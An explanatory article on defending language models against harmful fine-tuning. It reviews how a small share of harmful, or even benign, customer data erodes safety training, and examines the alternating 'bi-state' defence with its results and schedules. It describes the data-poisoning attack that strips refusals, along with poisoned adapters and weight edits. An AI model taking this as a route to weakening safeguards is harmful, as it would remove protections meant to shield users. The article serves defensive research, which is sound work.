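# Alternating between alignment data and user data during fine-tuning

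## How user data can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model a little further, on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better or answers in a particular style. Most customers who want this lack the hardware, and for many commercial models they also lack access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AI companies therefore sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, and the company trains the model on its own machines and lets the customer use the result. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. But this training can also undo the company's earlier work to make the model refuse dangerous requests, whether or not the customer intends it.

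According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start training jobs there since 7 May 2026, and active customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027. Other large providers still offer fine-tuning as of late 2026. Google Cloud fine-tunes its Gemini models on customers' data, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite among the available models, and Microsoft fine-tunes open models such as Llama-3.3-70B. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a somewhat different product, where customers write the training loop themselves and the company supplies the infrastructure. This difference matters because a provider can apply a defence that changes the training loop only if it controls that loop.

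### Two stages of training

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the service as a two-stage pipeline. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a pre-trained model on alignment data, the provider's own examples of safe answers. In the user fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model again on user data, the examples a customer has uploaded. The provider then hosts the resulting model and is responsible for its output. One alignment stage can serve every customer, but the user fine-tuning stage runs again for each request, so any defence in that stage must add little computation. *Lisa* nevertheless places its defence there, alternating between alignment data and user data.

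Both stages rely on supervised fine-tuning, in which every training example pairs a prompt x with a target answer y. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the cross-entropy loss measures how improbable the target answer looks to the model. For an answer of n tokens it is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where w stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss is close to zero when the model gives every target token a probability near one, and it grows as those probabilities shrink.

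A gradient step reduces this loss slightly. The training program draws a small batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In the standard experiment of Huang and colleagues, a batch holds 5 examples and the user data 5,000, so one pass takes 1,000 steps and the full run of 20 passes takes 20,000. The formula has no term for safety, so the loss on user data doesn't show whether a step that improves performance on the customer's task also makes refusals less likely.

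Updating every weight in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, so many services and most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, which together are called an adapter. Their product is added to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Huang and colleagues use two adapters of rank 8. They train the first on alignment data, merge it into the model, freeze the result and then train the second on the customer's task. The second adapter leaves the aligned model's weights unchanged but can still override its behaviour.

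### The threat model

In this setting, the customer controls only the data. A fraction p of the user data, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful examples, such as a request for help with a theft followed by real help. The remaining 1 − p consists of ordinary examples of the customer's task. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues) points out that customers may upload the harmful examples by accident or on purpose, and the training has the same effect either way. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers with more power, including some who edit the weights directly or publish poisoned adapters for others to download. Those attacks are outside this setting, in which the provider runs the training.

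Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot easily separate the harmful examples from the rest. A provider could filter the file before training, but filters miss some harmful examples. The one that Huang and colleagues tried classifies 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless, so if a file contained 500 harmful examples, about 39 would remain after filtering.

### Measuring the damage

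A fine-tuned model's harmful score is the percentage of its answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text, flags as unsafe. A lower score is better. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and none of these prompts appears in training. Yi and colleagues use the same kind of score, and their moderation model is beaver-dam-7b, from the group behind BeaverTails.

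Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's task, again measured on test examples held out from training. The main task in these experiments is SST-2, in which the model labels a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. Accuracy is the share of the 872 test sentences used here that it labels correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer counts as correct if the final number is right. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with no single right answer, "accuracy" means the share of the model's 122 answers that ChatGPT prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

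Differences of a point or so in the harmful score mean little, because with 1,000 prompts, chance in the choice of prompts alone gives a score near 50 a standard error of about 1.6 points. BeaverTails supplies nearly everything in the safety half of the experiment: the safe examples for alignment, the harmful examples in the user data, the test prompts and the moderation model. If a provider's customers upload a different kind of harmful material, its alignment data will probably match that material less closely.

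### Five per cent harmful data

Huang and colleagues first examined undefended fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the user data alone. They took Llama2-7B, released by Meta in 2023, in the version without Meta's chat training, and aligned it on 10,000 safe BeaverTails examples. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of SST-2 with a growing share of harmful ones mixed in. At a harmful ratio of 5%, or 250 examples, fine-tuning raised the harmful score from 33.9 to 49.1, compared with 34.6 after fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy on SST-2 was 95.30% with or without the harmful data.

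Yi and colleagues later ran a similar test on the newer Llama3-8B, with 1,000 examples of user data and a different alignment method. Fine-tuning damaged safety more than in the earlier test, and accuracy changed just as little.

| Harmful ratio | Huang and colleagues, Llama2-7B: harmful score | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Yi and colleagues, Llama3-8B: harmful score | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
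| 0% | 34.6 | 95.30 | – | – |
| 1% | – | – | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 95.30 | 56.6 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 94.95 | 67.9 | 95.0 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 95.76 | 72.9 | 95.1 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 95.30 | 73.8 | 94.6 |

On Llama2-7B, making 5% of the user data harmful causes nearly all of the increase in the harmfulness score. The score hardly changes as that share grows, and is only 52.6 when all of the user data is harmful. Llama3-8B degrades more gradually, from 34.2 with ten harmful examples to 73.8 with three hundred. The two columns differ in model, alignment method and amount of data, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these.

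Customers judge a fine-tuned model by how well it does their task, and by that measure a poisoned model and a clean one look the same, so a provider has to test for harm separately. Accuracy stays flat at lower harmful ratios because the SST-2 test set contains only sentences to classify, the model still sees thousands of those in training, and learning to answer questions about theft does not interfere. Accuracy falls to 90.94% at a harmful ratio of 50%, when harmful examples displace much of the task data, but the damage to safety occurs well before that point.

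Huang and colleagues also tracked the loss on the alignment data, which the alignment stage had reduced almost to zero. After fine-tuning, that loss was higher the more harmful data the user's file contained. They interpreted this as the harmful examples making the model forget what it had learned in the alignment stage. This interpretation motivates their defence, which is to keep training the model on alignment data during fine-tuning.

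### The aligned baseline

The 33.9 in that experiment is the aligned baseline, the harmful score of the aligned model before any user data. About a third of its answers to malicious prompts were already flagged as harmful. A reader who didn't know this would misjudge almost every number in the literature on this defence. For example, a score of 36 after fine-tuning is only about two points above the baseline, which means that fine-tuning did almost no harm.

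Percentage reductions in the raw score are misleading in the same way. At a harmful ratio of 10%, undefended fine-tuning gives a score of 51.6, which is 17.7 points above the baseline. A defence that lowered the score to 42.8 would prevent half of that increase but reduce the raw score by only about a sixth.

A harmful score below the baseline does not necessarily mean a model is safer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an unaligned copy of Llama2-7B on clean SST-2 data, and its harmful score was 24.1, about ten points below the aligned model's. The unaligned copy may have learned to answer "positive" or "negative" to everything, which no moderation model would flag, but they did not test this. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the unaligned copy's score rose to 54.9, above the aligned model's 49.1.

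Baseline scores differ between papers and can differ within one. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, undefended fine-tuning at a harmful ratio of 10% scores 51.6, but in their experiment with data filters it scores 46.2 at the same ratio. That gap is as large as some of the differences between defences, so it is safest to compare numbers from the same table.

### Harmless data can erode safety too

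Recent work suggests that filtering out harmful examples isn't enough, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model's rate of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, as judged by another language model. Google Cloud suggests that fine-tuning starts to be worthwhile at about 100 examples, the same number used in this experiment.

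That figure comes from full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and the result depends heavily on the method. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the rate at 2.4%, lower than at the start. Training on 5,000 examples with LoRA raised it to 44.8%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. So LoRA delays the damage on this model but doesn't prevent it. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 5,000 examples with LoRA raised the rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

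Other results are milder. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples with LoRA, and its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 went from 1.01 to 1.00. This fits what Guo and colleagues found with LoRA at that size, and also the Llama2-7B experiment, where clean data moved the harmful score by 0.7 points, or seven answers in a thousand. Li and colleagues confirm that purely benign examples can compromise an aligned model, but find that the success of attacks varies a great deal between models. These results suggest that harmless data can do serious damage under some training settings and almost none under others, and that a provider cannot tell which case applies without measuring.

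A provider could try to screen out the harmless examples that do the most damage, but Guo and colleagues found that a similar approach only partly worked. They used an existing method to rank the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful data, then trained a model on the 100 with the least similar gradients. The model still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

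The same experiments suggest that the model doesn't simply forget its safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken the model's refusals, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, fifty were enough. Ten examples can hardly teach a model from scratch what a dangerous request looks like. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises such requests internally and that fine-tuning disrupts the last part of the path from recognition to refusal. They studied only harmless data, so the conclusion may not carry over to user data that includes harmful examples. If it does, a provider may need only a little alignment data to keep refusals in place during fine-tuning.

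## Setting up the two-state training loop

A provider that wants a customised model to stay safe has two aims, a low loss on the customer's data and a low loss on its own safety data. Huang and colleagues put both into one objective. The provider looks for the weights w that minimise

f(w) + h(w),

where f is the cross-entropy loss on alignment data and h is the same loss on user data. Undefended fine-tuning minimises h alone. Each loss is an average over its own dataset, so 10,000 alignment examples carry no more weight in the sum than 5,000 user examples. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, ∇f(w) = −∇h(w), which means that any tiny change to the weights that lowers one loss raises the other by as much.

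The harmful examples are still part of h, so a model that minimised h perfectly would reproduce their answers. But the sum can favour a safe model because the two datasets conflict on only some examples. A refusal to explain how to commit a theft conflicts directly with a harmful answer to a similar question, but hardly at all with labelling a film review as positive. So f should offset the harmful part of h and have little effect on the customer's task.

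### The algorithm

Bi-state optimization (BSO) minimises this sum by working on one loss at a time. Some other defences mix both kinds of data in one stream, but BSO keeps them apart. The provider picks the number of steps in the alignment state (K1), the number in the user state (K2) and the number of cycles (T). Training then runs as follows:

1. Load the aligned model.
2. Alignment state: draw a batch of alignment data, compute the gradient ∇f on that batch and update the weights. Do this K1 times.
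3. User state: starting from the weights that step 2 produced, draw a batch of user data, compute the gradient ∇h and update the weights. Do this K2 times.
4. If fewer than T cycles have run, go back to step 2 with the weights that step 3 produced. Otherwise stop and deploy the model.

Only the source of the batches changes between the states. A provider that already runs a fine-tuning loop needs little more than a second data loader and a counter. The weights at each switch are the switching checkpoints. BSO continues training from them, while Lisa also penalizes moving away from them.

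Alternating between the two states approximates training on the summed loss f + h. With a small learning rate η, the weights move little during a cycle, so the two gradients hardly change. A cycle with K steps in each state then shifts the weights by about −ηK(∇f + ∇h), as would K steps on f + h. The approximation gets worse as the states get longer, because the weights can move far towards fitting one dataset before training switches to the other. If the split is uneven, the loss that gets more steps also has more influence on the result.

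### Alignment data, adapter and optimiser

For the alignment state, Huang and colleagues reuse the 10,000 safe BeaverTails examples from the alignment stage, so the defence requires no new data. The alignment stage goes through these examples 30 times, or 60,000 steps at a batch size of 5. The model therefore enters user fine-tuning with an alignment loss near zero, and the first alignment state has almost nothing to correct. Later alignment states matter more because user data has raised that loss by then.

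The alignment set does not have to contain ten thousand examples. *LSSF* (2026), which compares Lisa with a newer defence, runs Lisa with only 500 safe examples. In batches of five, a single alignment state of 100 steps would cover all of them. Some evidence suggests that larger sets protect better, though it comes from the alignment stage. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested T-Vaccine, which perturbs safety-critical layers during alignment so that the model better withstands later fine-tuning. Increasing the alignment set from 1,000 to 5,000 examples lowered the harmful score after an attack from 64.3 to 51.3, but raised training time from 0.3 to 3.08 hours.

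In the algorithm, w denotes the weights of the second LoRA adapter, which sits on top of the frozen aligned model. Both states train this adapter, so the alignment steps can directly reverse changes from the user-data steps.

Both states use a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate in the alignment stage. Both use the AdamW optimiser, which bases each update on running averages of recent gradients. With its usual settings, the average that sets the direction covers roughly the last ten steps. If the program keeps one optimiser throughout, as the single update line in the published algorithm suggests, the first few steps after a switch still partly follow the previous dataset. This effect hardly matters when a state lasts 100 steps, but it would influence much of a state that lasts only ten.

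### Ending on user data

In the published algorithm, every cycle ends with the user state, so the customer receives a model that has just trained on the customer's data for hundreds of steps in a row. A toy model with a single weight shows why the order matters. Suppose its alignment loss is lowest at 0, its user loss at 1 and their sum at 0.5. If each state halves the distance to its own minimum, the weight eventually alternates between 1/3 after each alignment state and 2/3 after each user state, never settling at 0.5. A provider that stops after a user state deploys the model at 2/3, where it is better at the customer's task but less safe than at 0.5.

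Finishing with one more alignment state would add only K1 steps. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples could restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning, so even a short final state might help. But their user data contained no harmful examples, and a final alignment state could also slightly reduce accuracy on the customer's task, so a provider would have to measure the effect on both safety and accuracy before adopting the change.

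### The default schedule

By default, Huang and colleagues give the alignment state 100 steps and the user state 900 in each cycle. The standard run makes 20 passes over 5,000 user examples, which takes 20,000 steps, or 20 cycles. The alignment state gets 2,000 of those steps and, at five examples per step, uses 10,000 examples, one full pass over the alignment data. The user state gets the other 18,000 steps.

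| Schedule (20,000 steps) | Alignment steps | Passes over alignment data | User steps | Passes over user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 100/900 | 2,000 | 1 | 18,000 | 18 |
| 500/500 | 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 10 |

This arithmetic assumes that alignment steps replace user steps within a fixed total. Huang and colleagues describe runs of BSO and Lisa that last 20,000 steps, which is consistent with that assumption. They also tested a 1000/0 split, which could never finish if the run had to complete 20 passes over the user data. However, they write that an even split requires more computation, which is true if the provider insists on 20 full passes over the customer's data. Those passes would take 40,000 steps at 500/500 and about 22,200 at 100/900. Providers should decide whether to fix the total number of steps or the number of passes, since a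 customer who has paid for 20 passes may object to the 18 that a 100/900 split allows within 20,000 steps.

The schedule changes with the task. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Huang and colleagues train for 50 passes over 5,000 examples, which takes 50,000 steps. Over those steps, the alignment state goes through its own data two and a half times.

Small files are more of a problem. A customer who uploads 50 examples, the number OpenAI suggests starting with, supplies only 10 steps per pass, or 200 steps in 20 passes. At 100/900, the run would spend 100 steps on alignment data that the model already fits, then 100 on user data, and end without returning to the alignment data, which would amount to undefended fine-tuning. A shorter cycle helps. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), Lisa worked best with a stronger proximal term and a 10/90 split, which keeps the default proportions but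 switches ten times as often. Even so, 200 steps would hold only two cycles, so a provider with many customers who upload small files would probably want to set K1 and K2 relative to the length of the run.

### What an even split achieves

Huang and colleagues first tested BSO at 500/500, on Llama2-7B with SST-2 as the customer's task. They report in their text that it lowers the harmful score by up to 4.2 points and costs up to 0.69 points of accuracy. The results in their table are better than that:

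| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, BSO | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, BSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 34.4 | 95.30 | 95.76 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 41.7 | 95.30 | 96.33 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 46.0 | 94.95 | 96.44 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 49.0 | 95.76 | 95.99 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 50.2 | 95.30 | 95.53 |
| 40% | 52.8 | 50.7 | 95.64 | 95.41 |

The largest reduction is 7.4 points, at a harmful ratio of 5%. Accuracy falls only at a ratio of 40%, by 0.23 points, or two of the 872 test sentences.

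With damage measured from the aligned baseline of 33.9, BSO prevents about half of it at a harmful ratio of 5%, a third at 10% and less than a fifth at 20%. The 2.1-point gain at 40% is small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason for this decline is that each user state contains more harmful examples as the ratio rises, while the amount of alignment data between user states stays the same. In 500 steps the model trains on 2,500 user examples, of which about 125 are harmful at 5% and about 1,000 at 40%.

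Some of the benefit may come from training less on the user data rather than from the alignment data. If the total is fixed at 20,000 steps, the model under BSO goes through the user data ten times instead of twenty, so it sees each harmful example half as often. The fair comparison would be undefended fine-tuning with ten passes. The steady accuracy suggests that ten passes are plenty for a task as simple as SST-2, but customers with harder tasks might lose more accuracy from halving the user steps.

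So an even split reduces the damage, but much of it remains, and half the training uses data the customer never asked for. A provider could try to get more from the same number of alignment steps by choosing better examples.

### Choosing the safety examples

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples protect a model best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 safe question-and-answer pairs. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, selects safety examples by what the answer does and the kind of harm involved.

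A "safe" dataset can include refusals of harmful instructions, careful answers to them, ordinary answers to harmless ones and even needless refusals. To compare these behaviours, the researchers used a classifier to sort the pool by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 random examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most, and the model's helpfulness stayed about the same with every type.

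A language model labelled each example with one or more categories of harm. The most consistent version of the method draws refusals evenly across those categories. Pham and colleagues compared it with random selection on 700 harmful BeaverTails prompts, where another model rated the answers from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). They also measured how often adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, produced an unsafe answer.

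| Safety examples added | Harm rating, random | Harm rating, balanced refusals | Attacks that succeed, random (%) | Attacks that succeed, balanced refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
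| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Selection matters most at 100 to 150 examples. By 500, the difference in harm ratings is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and most of the improvement comes from the number of examples. Balanced refusals also beat random selection on four other models, although the gap was small on Mistral with 100 examples (0.72 against 0.70).

In their abstract, Pham and colleagues claim a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. But that reduction matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, and it comes from a variant that picks refusals by their similarity to known examples of each harm. The same variant did slightly worse with 150 examples, so the 41% is partly luck. Balanced refusals reduced harm by 33% with 100 examples.

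These experiments used harmless user data in a single mixed stream, so their results may not carry over to BSO. Still, one is directly relevant to BSO's alignment data. Pham and colleagues took harmful BeaverTails questions, had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers as refusals, and compared these refusals with ordinary BeaverTails pairs marked safe, the kind that Huang and colleagues use. The refusals led to fewer successful attacks at every sample size. Rewriting about 3,000 answers cost roughly $0.70, so a provider that uses BeaverTails for the alignment state could do the same for almost nothing. If that state already goes through 10,000 examples, rewriting the answers is more promising than selecting examples carefully.

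In *Pharmacist*, Liu and colleagues instead train a selector to rank the examples. It favours those that keep the loss on held-out safety data low after a simulated training step on harmful data. With 5,000 examples and ordinary supervised alignment, this gave a harmful score of 61, compared with 65 for randomly chosen examples. Selection again happened in the alignment stage, before any training on user data.

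### Too many refusals

More safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. As they added safety examples, the model refused more of these questions, while the reductions in harm became smaller.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, found severe over-refusal after training on safety data alone. They trained a Llama 3.1 model on 2,400 random examples from an existing safety dataset. The model gave unsafe answers to only 2.3% of harmful prompts, averaged over their tests, but refused 52% of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. They then built a set of the same size, half of it harmless prompts of this kind paired with helpful answers. With this set, over-refusal fell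 to 28% and unsafe answers rose to 4.4%. They had also selected the safety half more carefully, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole difference.

BSO may cause less over-refusal than this, because the model also trains on a customer's ordinary examples. But the two measures that Huang and colleagues use would mostly fail to detect over-refusal. A model that refuses everything does very well on the harmful score, and a test of film reviews contains nothing to refuse. A provider that fills the alignment state with refusals should therefore include some harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and test the finished model on other prompts of this kind.

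### Only supervised examples

Huang and colleagues tested BSO and Lisa only on models they had aligned with supervised examples, and their alignment state uses the same kind of data. Many commercial models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce output that scores higher on a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. Huang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test whether their method extends to RLHF.

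Their experiments leave two cases untested. A provider could align a model with RLHF and still use supervised refusals in the alignment state. That requires no change to the loop, but the refusals might differ in style from those the model already gives, and training on them could make its behaviour worse in other ways. Or the provider could use RLHF in the alignment state itself. The loss f would then no longer be an average over fixed answers, because the model would have to write new answers at each step for the reward model to score. Each alignment step would take much more compute, and the provider would have to repeat these steps for every customer. Direct preference optimization would fit the loop more easily because it trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

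## Dividing the steps between the two states

An alignment step takes about as much computation as a user step, so a provider wants to run as few alignment steps as possible. Twenty full passes over 5,000 user examples would take 200,000 steps in total with 900 alignment steps and 100 user steps per cycle, but about 22,200 with 100 and 900. Huang and colleagues varied the split between the two states while keeping each cycle at 1,000 steps. The customer's task was again SST-2, with a harmful ratio of 10%.

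| Alignment/user steps (K1/K2) | Harmful score | Points above the aligned baseline | Passes over user data in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 14.5 | 18 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 17.7 | 20 |

The harmful score rises with every step moved to the user state. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues write that too few alignment steps can increase the score by up to 17.6%. That figure is the difference, in points, between the 1000/0 and 0/1000 rows. But the 1000/0 run never trains on the customer's data, so it returns the aligned model, and the 0/1000 run is undefended fine-tuning. The 17.6 points are therefore all the damage the user data can do in this setting. Among the runs that use both datasets, the widest gap is 11.1 points,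 between 900/100 and 100/900.

Most of that gap lies between alignment shares of 90% and 50%, the range providers would least like to use. Cutting the share from 90% to 50% worsens the score by 8.7 points. Cutting it again to 10% worsens the score by only 2.4 more, which is not much more than the choice of prompts could produce by chance. (In the paper's main comparison, BSO at 100/900 scores 49.0, not 48.4.) So a provider unwilling to use more than half its steps for alignment loses little by going down to a tenth, but at that point BSO prevents only about 3 of the 17.7 points of damage.

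As with the even split, some of the benefit may come from training less on the user data, which training covers only twice at 900/100. When Huang and colleagues ran undefended fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of the usual number and so a fifth of the steps, the harmful score was 44.7 instead of 51.6. That run is an imperfect control because its data also included fewer distinct harmful examples. The table doesn't report accuracy, so we can't tell how much the customer loses when the user state shrinks to 100 steps.

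### Three warning signs

To find out why short alignment states work badly, Huang and colleagues plotted three quantities over the course of training.

The alignment loss f(w) measures how well the model still fits the provider's safe answers. It rises steeply when the alignment state is short and stays lowest at 900/100.

The gradient norm, ‖∇f(w) + ∇h(w)‖, is the length of the gradient of the summed loss. It is zero at the minimum of f + h, so it should shrink during training. At 900/100 it falls to nearly zero. At 100/900 it drops at first and then starts to rise, which Huang and colleagues call convergence instability.

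Drift is the distance the weights travel between one switching checkpoint and the next. It too is smallest at 900/100, and at 100/900 it is still considerable after 20,000 steps.

A provider could monitor all three during a customer's run. The alignment loss takes the least compute, since it requires only the model's predictions on a sample of safe examples, and it is the most directly relevant to safety. The gradient norm requires both gradients at the same weights, averaged over many batches, because a batch of five examples gives a very noisy estimate. Drift requires a stored copy of the adapter from the last switch.

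### Whether drift is the cause

Huang and colleagues suspect that drift causes the other two symptoms. On their account, a small drift keeps the weights from moving to a point that suits one dataset but not the other. They introduce this idea as a conjecture, but elsewhere in the paper they call drift the apparent "root cause", and in the conclusion they write as if this were established.

The plots show only that the three quantities change together when the split changes. A longer user state lets the weights drift farther, but it also gives the model more passes over the harmful examples and fewer over the safe ones. Either of these changes in exposure could raise the harmful score even if drift had no effect. Separating the effect of drift from that of exposure would require runs with the same split but different amounts of drift. Lisa's penalty comes closer to such a test, but it also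 slows learning from all the user data, including the harmful examples.

Later experiments give further reason to doubt that distance alone matters. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its weights could move from the aligned model's. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. The experiment did not test BSO, since it measured distance from the aligned model instead of the last switching checkpoint and had no alignment state to pull the weights back. It still shows that a model can become very harmful while its weights stay close to the aligned model's.

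One explanation is that the direction of travel matters more than its length. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a standard approximation for a small change Δ in the weights of a well-aligned model:

loss of alignment ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to moving the weights in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, a short move along one of them does more damage than a long move in any other direction. Huang and colleagues count all directions equally when they measure drift.

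A model that moves farther from its starting point can end up safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in turn and compared two uses of the same 500 safety examples. The model either trained on the supplied answers, as it does in BSO's alignment state, or learned to match the original model's outputs. Training on the answers left the rate of successful attacks an average of 51.1 points below the original model's, compared with 5.4 points for matching. It also turned the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, farther from where it began. This movement was in the model's activity, not its weights, and the safer model also refused far more harmless requests.

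### A one-dimensional example

In the toy model with a single weight, we can calculate exactly what an uneven split does. Let the alignment loss be f(w) = w²/2 and the user loss be h(w) = (w − 1)²/2, so that their minima are still at 0 and 1 and the minimum of their sum is still at 0.5. The gradients are w and w − 1, so with a step size of 0.001, each alignment step multiplies w by 0.999, and each user step multiplies the distance from w to 1 by 0.999.

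Write a = 0.999^K1 and b = 0.999^K2. An alignment state that starts at w ends at aw. The user state then takes the weight to

1 − b(1 − aw) = 1 − b + abw.

The process has settled when a full cycle brings the weight back to where it began, so that w = 1 − b + abw. Solving for w gives

w = (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

This is the weight at the end of each user state. At the end of each alignment state, the weight is a times this value. For a 500/500 split, a and b are both about 0.607, so the weight varies between 0.38 and 0.62. For a 100/900 split, a is about 0.905 and b about 0.406, so the weight varies between 0.85 and 0.94.

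| Split | After the alignment state | After the user state | K2/(K1+K2) | Drift | Alignment loss after the user state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.01 |
| 700/300 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.08 |
| 500/500 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.19 |
| 300/700 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.207 | 0.32 |
| 100/900 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.44 |

In every row the weight is close to K2/(K1+K2). This is because, when the step size η is small, 1 − a is close to ηK1, 1 − b is close to ηK2 and 1 − ab is close to η(K1+K2), so w tends to K2/(K1+K2). That value gives the exact minimum of K1·f + K2·h. A provider that chooses 100/900 in effect gives the customer's data nine times the weight of its own safety data, even if its stated objective weights them differently.

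In addition to this bias, the weight oscillates over a range of roughly ηK1K2/(K1+K2), which shorter cycles reduce. With one alignment step followed by nine user steps, the weight stays between 0.8996 and 0.9005, so the oscillation is almost gone, but the bias is as large as before.

The drift column fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' preferred explanation. Drift is the same at 900/100 and 100/900, yet the alignment loss is about forty times higher at 100/900. In this model the loss depends on where the weight settles, and the distance between checkpoints is almost useless for predicting that.

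### The same effect elsewhere

Optimization researchers had described both halves of this behaviour before anyone applied alternation to safety. In *Convergence rates of the stochastic alternating algorithm for bi-objective optimization*, Liu and Vicente (2022) studied a loop that takes n_a gradient steps on one loss and then n_b on the other, as BSO does. They proved that for convex losses and a shrinking step size, the loop minimises a weighted sum in which the first loss has weight n_a/(n_a + n_b). They present this as an advantage because varying the split produces the whole range of compromises between the two losses.

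The same effect is unwanted in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that devices that take more steps per round pull the average towards their own data. For quadratic losses like the ones above, the averaged model settles at the mean of the devices' minima, weighted by their step counts. With minima at 0 and 1 and step counts of 100 and 900, that is again 0.9, although the devices train in parallel and BSO's states take turns.

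Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, explains that a method that cycles through several losses with a constant step size typically keeps oscillating rather than converging to a single point. The iterates at each position in the cycle converge to their own limit, and the spread between those limits is roughly proportional to the step size.

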